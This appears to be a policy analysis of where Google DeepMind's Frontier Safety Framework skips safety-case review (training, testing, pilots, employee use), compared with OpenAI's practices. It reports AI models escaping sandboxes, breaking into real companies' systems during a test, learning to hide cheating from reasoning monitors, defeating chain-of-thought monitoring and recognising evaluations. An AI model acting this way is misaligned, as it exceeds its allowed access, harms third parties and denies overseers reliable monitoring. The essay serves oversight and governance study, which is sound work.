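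Barrett and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company gives trusted outsiders confidential access to the evidence, with more access for more dangerous deployments. This would probably also make reviews faster, since the outsiders would not have to guess at details Google already knows. Four person-months of work would take a full-time team of eight about two weeks, if they could divide it efficiently. Google could start such a review while its teams were still developing the safeguards, when any problems the reviewers found would be easier to fix.

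## What does the review leave out?

Google's safety case review does not cover training, and it covers testing only if the test counts as a deployment. It also leaves out internal use that Google considers small (under version 3.0) or not high-risk (under version 3.1). If a model has reached only a misuse threshold, the review leaves out all employee use of it. Two incidents in 2026 showed that a model can get past its intended limits while a company is still training or testing it.

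### Training

Version 3.0 explicitly exempts further development from the review. Google kept this exemption in version 3.1 and also applied it to the new stealth threshold.

Suppose a model has reached automation level 1, and Google's researchers want to spend three more months training it to design better experiments. Under either version, they can start without a safety case and need one only when they want to deploy the improved model across the company.

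Google still has to protect the model's weights during the three months, and the recommended level for this model is 4. Google also says it applies safety mitigations during training, but it sets no minimum for them and doesn't require anyone to approve them.

There are good reasons to treat training differently from deployment. A model in training has no customers who could misuse it. Its developers also can't fully describe it in advance, because they don't know what training will produce. And more training is often how a company would fix a dangerous model. If a model has learned to leave failed experiments out of its reports, the remedy may be more training, which a mandatory review could delay.

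These reasons apply better to pre-training than to reinforcement learning (RL). In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a large dataset and takes no actions. In RL, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. These tasks may involve running programs and using tools, so the model can cause some of the same problems in training as in use.

OpenAI had an incident of this kind on 20 September 2026. During a training run, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI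 then paused training of its most capable models.

If this had happened at Google, the framework would not have required a safety case for the run, whatever the model's abilities. The security criterion might not have helped either, because an agent can query a chatbot without anyone copying or altering the model's weights. But some security measures would help with both problems. For example, Google's list of possible measures at level 2+, a new security level in version 3.1, includes processing untrusted inputs in a sandbox.

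Training can also weaken the safeguards that a later safety case relies on. One safeguard Google suggests for internal use is monitoring the model's written reasoning. If an automated grader lowers the model's reward whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it. The monitor would then find nothing, and the safety case would look stronger than it was. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Before training, the company could prevent this problem by changing one grader. If the review happens just before deployment, a reviewer would have to notice that the model had learned to hide something, and the company might have to repeat months of training.

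It is also unclear where training ends and deployment begins when one model helps to train another. If Google has an existing model grade a new model's answers, this is further development of the new model, but it also looks like using the existing model to automate ML R&D, which is one of Google's examples of high-risk internal deployment in version 3.1. Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or "applying it to certain real-world tasks," which would probably include the grading. Google's definition refers only to releasing a model to employees, so a team could argue that grading for an automated training program needs no review. But a misaligned grader could pass its flaws on to the new model.

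### OpenAI's position on safety cases for training

Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI took a similar position after its September incident. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because AI models develop new abilities in ways that make the models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

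OpenAI's guidelines are more specific about approval than Google's framework. Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. They would include the chief scientist and people responsible for research and for safety. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to track where they have used a misaligned model to grade answers or generate data, so that they can undo the effects.

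The individual veto is the most useful of these ideas, because it would let a safety manager overrule the heads of research. Google doesn't say whether anyone in its governance function could do that. But all of OpenAI's reviewers would still work for OpenAI, and would be under the same commercial pressure as Google's.

OpenAI's guidelines apply only to RL training, not to internal or external deployment, so they cover almost exactly what Google's review leaves out. In September, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them. By 18 November, it wrote that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. thezvi wrote that fully implementing the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today," but didn't know whether that would be enough.

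Before these incidents, OpenAI had promised some protection during training. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a High threshold. At the more dangerous Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans." Google could have used its two ML R&D thresholds the same way, requiring a review before deployment at acceleration level 1 and adding a review of further training at automation level 1.

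METR lists conditions for halting development as a common element of companies' safety policies. Google dropped its own after version 2.0 of its policy.

Google has since made a promise about training that is separate from its framework. On 29 September 2026, it and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, signatories should have internal controls to monitor models during both training and deployment, and an outside party should assess these practices. The accord is voluntary, and monitoring a training run is a weaker requirement than approving it in advance, but by signing, Google publicly accepted that training needs oversight.

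### Tests before release

Google doesn't treat testing as a separate stage in either version of the framework. When its own staff test a model that is still in development, the test is presumably part of further development and needs no safety case. If Google gives the model to an outside company for testing, that might count as an external deployment, so it is less clear whether a safety case is needed.

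*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in May 2026 in which Irregular, an evaluation contractor, gave a Gemini model a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The model was not supposed to have internet access, but it did, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one. The model broke into the systems of three real companies. According to Google, it stopped each time it realised what it had done.

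Google told the Wall Street Journal that it didn't regard the incidents as misalignment, because the model had stopped by itself. It also saw no need to disclose them publicly, because the companies had suffered no harm, as Engadget reported in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google confirmed the incidents in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar ones.

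Google can reasonably argue that this was not misalignment, because the testers had asked the model to break into a company and it stopped when it found that the company was real. But this makes the gap in the framework more important. A model can do damage during a test without having aims of its own, simply by following instructions in an environment that somebody has set up badly. A safety case about whether the model is trustworthy would not reveal that mistake.

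The model also got into the real systems before it stopped. A more capable model could do much more in the same time. Irregular says it notified the relevant AI companies in late July. If Google found out this way, about two months passed before anyone there knew that its model had entered three companies' systems.

Google could not require a full safety case before every test, because the safety case depends on the test results. To show that a model can't get harmful code past the monitoring, testers have to let it try. Some tests also require a version of the model without its usual safeguards, to find out what the model could do if someone removed them.

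But this argument against reviewing the model too early doesn't explain why nobody should have to approve the test environment. Before a hacking exercise, an independent engineer could check that the model has no route to the internet, that the invented targets don't share names with real ones, and that somebody will receive an alert if the model gets out. This check might take a day, wouldn't require any conclusion about the model's abilities, and would probably have prevented the May incidents.

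Google hasn't said which Gemini model was involved, only that it was not the latest. It also hasn't said whether it counted Irregular's access as an external deployment. If a model has reached a CCL and Google counts such access as an external deployment, version 3.1 requires approval and a safety case, even for a small private trial. If Google counts the access as part of development, version 3.1 requires neither. Google could remove the uncertainty by adding a sentence about contractors to its glossary.

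### Limited internal use

Small pilots need no safety case under version 3.0, and under version 3.1 they need one only if the use is high-risk.

The best argument for exempting pilots is that companies learn from them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI let some employees use a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole tasks instead of single actions. It then restored limited access.

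A safety case written before this pilot would have relied on the tests that missed the problem, so the governance function might well have accepted it. The pilot gave OpenAI better evidence, at a scale where it was easy to stop. If Google required a full safety case for every pilot, its teams would have fewer chances to find such failures before a wider release.

The same example shows why a pilot needs some safeguards from the start. The failures happened while employees were using the model, so its actions could have had real effects. OpenAI could respond because it noticed the failures and was able to withdraw the model. Google's framework does not require a team to have monitoring or a way to shut the model down before it begins a small pilot. A short approval could cover only monitoring, shutdown, what the model may access and when the pilot must end.

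Other companies do the safety review at different points. OpenAI's staged process requires one before even a small pilot, but its formal commitment, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers internal deployment only "in some cases," where a model might get around oversight.

Anthropic has reviewed an agentic model before using it more broadly inside the company. This approach allows an early pilot but requires a decision before wider deployment. It resembles Google's rule in version 3.0 and has the same problem with pilots that grow gradually.

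### Employees and the misuse thresholds

The review of internal deployment has never applied to Google's misuse CCLs. In version 3.1, Google states that the condition on deployment mitigations applies "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development." Its stated reason is that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to deal with insider misuse at the current thresholds.

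Before publicly releasing a model that can significantly help someone make a biological weapon, Google needs a safety case showing, for example, that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests. But Google's employees could use a version that doesn't refuse, and the framework would not require a safety case for that.

This is fairly reasonable, because Google knows who its employees are and can limit which of them use the model. Some employees also need a version without refusals, because they have to see what the model does without safeguards in order to build or test them.

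The number of people with access also matters. If one person in a million would try to use such a model for a weapon, there would be about 500 such people among 500 million members of the public. The expected number would be about 0.2 among Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and 0.002 among 2,000 employees with special access. Background checks might reduce those last two numbers further.

These invented figures support Google's position only if Google restricts access to the version without refusals. The chance that at least one user is dangerous would still be about 17% with 185,000 users, but about 0.2% with 2,000. Google mentions access restrictions but doesn't say how many employees may use a model that has reached a misuse threshold, or whether they normally get the version with safeguards. An attacker who took over an employee's account would also avoid the background check.

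Version 3.1 does strengthen protection against insiders by raising the recommended security level for the misuse CCLs from 2 to 2+. Level 2+ may include dedicated insider-risk teams and identity checks for staff with sensitive access. These measures mainly protect the weights, but an insider-risk team could also catch someone misusing the model.

A larger problem is that baseline controls on employees do little to limit what a model might do by itself. This matters most in the cyber domain. The Gemini model in the May test broke into real companies although nobody involved had bad intentions. The framework treats a model's hacking ability as dangerous only when outsiders use it. If a stronger model reached the cyber CCL but not the stealth threshold or either ML R&D threshold, Google could therefore let every engineer run agents based on it without a safety case.

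OpenAI responded differently to a model with strong hacking abilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. After deciding that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools, including in ordinary internal use. It also applied its strictest security rules to research work with the model and kept many projects on hold until they met those rules.

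Google leaves open the possibility of a change, saying that it monitors for future risks from insider misuse and that more measures are unnecessary "at this stage." The simplest improvement would be to extend the review of high-risk internal deployments to models at the cyber CCL, at least when they work as agents with access to other systems. For the biological threshold, where the main danger is a person with bad intentions, stricter limits on access may be enough.

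### Would more reviews cost too much?

Given its emphasis on proportionality, Google might defend these gaps by arguing that reviewing every experiment would do more harm than good. Most of an AI company's many experiments involve models too small or too limited to cause severe harm. Reviews would delay all of them, including experiments meant to make models safer, and people who write hundreds of safety cases a year may start to copy them from one another.

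The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case took about four person-months. If Google ran 1,000 experiments a year and reviewed each with the same effort, it would need more than 330 full-time reviewers.

But few people propose anything like this. OpenAI's guidelines cover frontier RL runs, and Google could limit a review of training to models that have already reached a CCL. At the same effort per run, reviewing ten such runs a year would take 40 person-months, or between three and four full-time reviewers. Google could reduce this further by approving a standard training environment once, with no internet access and constant monitoring, and then reviewing only the runs that depart from it.

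The safeguards would cost much more than the reviewers. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). If the inference in a training run costs $50 million, monitoring it would add about $10 million. OpenAI said the overhead varied a lot between workloads, and that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," including a two-week pause in RL training on models it intended to deploy.

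Two results give some evidence of what the money buys. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within minutes, while the run was still going. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack on Hugging Face through the new system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the attack and knew what the system needed to catch. Both results come from OpenAI itself.

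Delay may worry a company more than the direct cost, because its competitors can keep training during a pause. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that all developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. As A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Google similarly argues in its framework that some mitigations have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

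Common standards would need a shared measure of when they apply, and none exists yet. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies can still slow down without an agreement. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

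Requiring a safety case for every experiment would be disproportionate, but that is a poor reason to exempt all further development. Google's exemption covers both a one-hour test of a training setting and months of RL on a model that could already replace a research team. A proportionate rule would distinguish between them by what the model can do and what it can access during the run. Google already makes this kind of distinction for internal deployment in version 3.1, and could extend it to training and testing.

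### The checks at each stage

The table compares Google's rules for a model at a CCL with the practices OpenAI described between August and November 2026. It omits Google's security mitigations because they apply at every stage.

| Stage | Google: model at a misuse CCL | Google: model at an ML R&D CCL | OpenAI: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No safety case review | No safety case review | Monitoring of RL runs, no live internet access, and safety documentation before an RL run continues (proposed in September) |
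| Testing | No review of Google's own tests; unclear for contractors' tests | No review of Google's own tests; unclear for contractors' tests | Sandboxes and monitoring of evaluations |
| Limited internal use | Baseline controls on employees | Version 3.0: no review. Version 3.1: safety case review if the use is high-risk | Safety review before internal deployment, then monitoring of all use with tools |
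| Large-scale or high-risk internal use | Baseline controls on employees | Version 3.0: safety case review if large-scale. Version 3.1: safety case review if high-risk | The same as for limited internal use |
| External release | Safety case review | Safety case review | A further safety review |

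## Has any Gemini model been through the review?

Probably no Gemini model has been through the review. Google requires it only for models that reach one of the two ML R&D CCLs, and in November 2025 it found that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither. In October 2026 it named three thresholds that the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon might be approaching, and neither ML R&D CCL was among them. Based on those findings, Google did not need an accepted safety case to use either model internally. It could have reviewed one voluntarily, but the findings wouldn't show whether it did.

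Argon may still have needed a different kind of approval. One of the three thresholds was the stealth and situational awareness TCL, which has its own, lighter process for internal use. Thousands of Google employees were already using the model by the time the company published that verdict.

### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

When Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 in September 2025, its leading model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had not reached any CCL under the previous version. Gemini 3 Pro, released two months later, gave outsiders an early chance to see how the company would apply the new rule.

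Google DeepMind ran its full set of early warning evaluations and recorded "CCL not reached" for both acceleration and automation. It found the same result in every other domain and judged the model acceptable for deployment. Under version 3.0, that judgment also covered internal use.

The company did list the danger that the review is meant to address. Its ML R&D threats included a growing reliance on AI for research, in which a highly capable but untrusted assistant "could subtly subvert development."

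The verdict also depends on which version of the framework Google applies. In August 2025, Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but further analysis showed that it hadn't. Three months later, under version 3.0, Gemini 3 Pro did not even meet the alert threshold for that CCL. Google DeepMind explained that the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm.

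That may well be true, but it means that "not reached" can reflect a change in the threshold as well as the model's ability. Google rewrote the ML R&D thresholds in the same edition and dropped the example of a doubling in the pace of progress. It therefore judged Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro against different ML R&D standards.

### The models before Argon

Google released several more models over the next eleven months. The first major one was Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks at the time. Four Flash models, from 3.5 to 3.8, followed between May and September, according to Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*.

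Google may not have run a full set of tests on each of these, since it can skip them for a new version without material changes. This could matter for a model like Gemini 3.6 Flash, which *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes as based on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Still, Google's findings about Argon make it unlikely that any of these models had reached an ML R&D CCL. The blogger thezvi judged Argon "clearly much stronger" than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Google called it a significant step up from previous Gemini models in the areas the framework covers. If Argon couldn't replace a research team, the weaker models presumably couldn't either.

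The acceleration threshold needs a separate argument because, in version 3.0 and later, it depends on what a model has already done for AI research, and Google's researchers had used the older models for longer. But in October 2026 Google found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole. If an older model had substantially sped up Google's work, the company should have noticed then.

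### What Google concluded about Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages, much longer than the company's earlier frontier safety reports. In the summary, quoted by thezvi, Google says it cannot rule out that Argon, without mitigations, is approaching three thresholds: the cyber CCL, the biological information CCL, and the stealth TCL.

This wording is cautious even by the framework's standards. A model "approaching" a threshold has not necessarily reached it, and Google says only that it cannot rule this out. thezvi found the layout of the report's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing." Google says it has responded by implementing mitigations for the new capabilities.

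The three thresholds have different consequences for internal use under version 3.1:

| Threshold | Google's verdict on Argon | Approval needed for internal use if the model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| ML R&D CCLs | Not among the thresholds it could not rule out | Accepted safety case for high-risk uses |
| Cyber and biological CCLs | Cannot rule out that Argon is approaching them | None |
| Stealth TCL | Cannot rule out that Argon is approaching it | Acceptance of the remaining risk for high-risk uses, without a safety case |

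Google may therefore have reviewed a safety case for Argon before releasing it to the public, because of what outsiders could do with its hacking or biology capabilities. The framework would not have required that safety case to cover Google's own engineers.

The stealth verdict differs from the year before, when Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, the earlier threshold with an almost identical definition. Because the standard for stealth hardly changed between the two reports, the new verdict is good evidence that the models had become more capable of getting around oversight, or at least that Google had become less sure they couldn't.

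### Faster research and automated research

Google also added an assessment of how far AI has automated research within Google DeepMind, whereas for Gemini 3 Pro it had relied on test scores. Google DeepMind concludes that, at the time of Argon, AI research had not become significantly faster end to end, and AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

"End to end" matters here because speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole project by less. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend three weeks writing code, three deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and four waiting for training runs to finish. If a model cuts the coding to one week, coding becomes three times as fast, but the whole project still takes eight weeks and is only 25% faster.

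If the model takes over all the coding and half the decisions, and does its share almost instantly, the project takes five and a half weeks. Research is then about 1.8 times as fast, which is still less than the doubling in version 2.0's example, even though the model does three quarters of the work that people used to do.

A finding about speed can therefore miss much of the risk from a misaligned model. The model's opportunities for sabotage depend on how much of the work it does and how carefully people check that work, and both can change a lot before the pace of research does. Google's second finding, that "humans remain involved", is more relevant, but the phrase could describe a researcher who chooses every experiment or one who approves a batch of finished results once a week.

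People could also disagree about what counts as "significant" in the first finding. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that when Google announced its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster." Research can go somewhat faster without reaching the threshold, so his statement doesn't contradict the safety report, but outsiders can't tell how close the speedup is to the threshold.

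### The loss-of-control assessment

The part of the Argon report closest to a safety case for internal use is its "holistic assessment" of loss-of-control risks. Loss of control usually means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Google groups both the ML R&D CCLs and the stealth TCL under this term.

According to the summary that thezvi quotes, the assessment covers the risks "potentially posed by our models." The plural suggests that it covers more than Argon. That would make sense for a company where several models work on the same code, since a weaker model might check a stronger one's changes or copy a flaw from them.

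Google DeepMind begins the assessment with its main findings and scope, followed by about six pages of detail and three on the key assumptions. A separate assessment of the model's alignment covers cheating, overreach (doing more than the user asked) and specification gaming (following the letter of an instruction but not its purpose).

Separating the two assessments is useful because the risk a model poses depends on more than its tendencies. A model with a slight tendency to cheat might pose little risk if it can only suggest code to an attentive engineer, but it might pose a serious risk if it can change the software that trains its successors. An assessment of loss of control therefore has to combine the model's tendencies with its abilities, its access and the safeguards around it.

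The holistic assessment is probably the same one the framework requires for a model at the stealth threshold. If so, it covers high-risk internal use. Google also has a platform for monitoring its agents and responding when they misbehave.

#### Is it a safety case?

In the headings and the quoted summary, Google calls the document an assessment and does not use the term "safety case." The two differ partly in form. Findings, evidence and a list of assumptions are most of what a safety case needs, but Google would still have to connect them to a main claim, for example that Argon will not cause severe harm through its work inside the company.

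By calling Argon's document an assessment, Google has promised only what the stealth threshold requires, even if the document's reasoning would satisfy the stricter rule for the ML R&D CCLs.

Google could not simply reuse the inability argument it published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once Google can't rule out that a model could evade human oversight if no additional mitigations were in place, it has to rely at least partly on those mitigations or on the model's good behaviour.

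#### How much the assumptions have to carry

Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses in Argon's case. Safeguards that monitor the model's written reasoning work only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. thezvi describes the results as mixed: Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat this monitoring when it has a motive, though it then does worse on hard tasks.

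This gives a company some protection against elaborate sabotage, which a model would probably have to plan in writing, but less against simple changes. An agent may not need difficult reasoning to weaken an access control by editing one line of code, so a clean record of its reasoning would be weak evidence that the change was innocent.

Evidence of good behaviour has a different problem because Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models did. thezvi found evidence both for and against this distorting the results. In one passage of its reasoning, Argon rejects hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run, giving as its reason that "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper."

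Argon made the right choice, but its reason is not very reassuring. A model that avoids sabotage because researchers might write about it could behave differently in ordinary work, where it has no reason to expect a research paper. An engineer who avoids sabotage because it would harm people would still have that reason in ordinary work. A single passage can't show how Argon would behave elsewhere.

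### Argon inside Google before its release

The Indian Express reported that Google's engineers were already using Argon for daily tasks such as debugging, migrating large codebases and designing algorithms when the company announced the model on 30 September 2026. The general release followed on 13 October, and the safety report appeared the same month.

According to Business Today, Argon agents were helping Google rewrite C and C++ programs, some with more than 800,000 lines of code, in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The Chrome team used the model to separate the browser's core code for handling web pages from a folder of about six million lines. Google said this took weeks instead of months, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*, published at the time of the general release, so the Chrome project may well have begun before the announcement.

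Neither project is AI research, so the thousands of users alone would not make this a high-risk deployment under version 3.1. Algorithm design is more ambiguous. A better method for training Gemini might count as automating ML R&D, but a better method for sorting search results probably would not.

Google's plans for cybersecurity come closest to its own definition of high-risk use. Kavukcuoglu said the company would release Argon "without cyber guardrails" to trusted defenders and its own internal teams, so that they could use its full abilities to find and repair software flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. If the internal teams use Argon to build Google's internal security infrastructure, that would match one of the framework's two examples of high-risk use.

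The plan makes sense because a defender needs to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is little help with that. But a model working on Google's defences has unusual opportunities to weaken them. If Google treats Argon as having reached the stealth threshold, such a deployment needs approval first.

#### Did Google assess the risk in time?

The safety report shows that Google had assessed Argon by October. It is harder to establish what the company had concluded when its engineers began using the model. The other release documents came out no earlier. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on 13 October, the same date as the current model card.

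The delay is weak evidence that Google acted too late. A 217-page report takes time to write, so much of the testing must have happened well before publication. Google may also have finished its full assessment before giving Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders on 30 September, as version 3.1 normally requires for a first external deployment.

But even that date would have been too late, because engineers were already using Argon. To find out whether approval came before high-risk use, an outsider would need to know when that use began, when Google first suspected that Argon might meet the stealth threshold, and when the governance function accepted the remaining risk. For example, if engineers gave Argon access to security software on 1 September and the governance function considered the model on 25 September, Google would have assessed it before its announcement but after 24 days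 of internal use.

Google might reply that the threshold did not apply until its tests were complete. That would follow the rule's wording but defeat much of its purpose, because a model is no safer while its developer waits for results. Now that Google can't rule out that Argon has reached the stealth threshold, a simple precaution would be to treat each new flagship as having reached it until tests show otherwise.

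### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can compare Google's verdicts with its definitions to see which approvals should follow. They can also test the released model themselves, for instance by giving Argon coding tasks and checking whether it cheats or hides its reasoning. However, the public version may have different safeguards from the one used inside Google.

Outsiders can't check whether Argon has significantly accelerated AI research, which is the finding that decides whether the review is obligatory. They would need records of Google's projects, the computing power each one used and the share of the work that AI did. Published figures are a poor substitute. Google said that Argon was helping to increase code submissions by agents in Antigravity, its coding tool, by more than 35%, while reducing the share of changes that engineers had to reverse. But agents can submit more code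 without speeding up development of the next Gemini model.

Independent testing helps somewhat, though less for loss of control than for misuse. The Argon report has a section on external testing for each of the three misuse domains, but none for ML R&D or loss of control. Outside testers may have contributed to those two assessments in other ways. Independent evidence would be most useful there, because both areas concern Google's own behaviour as well as the model's.

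More detail would also make the published results easier to judge. thezvi welcomed the length of the report but often found scores with "no way to tell what they meant." He also objected that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that the new model always came out ahead. For internal deployment, Google could add a short table listing each high-risk use, the threshold that applied, and the date the governance function accepted the risk. This would not reveal how Google's monitoring works.

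The next review result to look for is Gemini 4 Carbon's. Google said its teams had seen Carbon work for days on difficult engineering tasks, and it first offered the model externally to a selected group of cybersecurity experts. On 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind's list of model cards did not include Carbon. The company may have assessed the model without publishing the result, or it may have treated the limited release as low-risk, which would allow it to postpone the full assessment while its own teams kept using Carbon.
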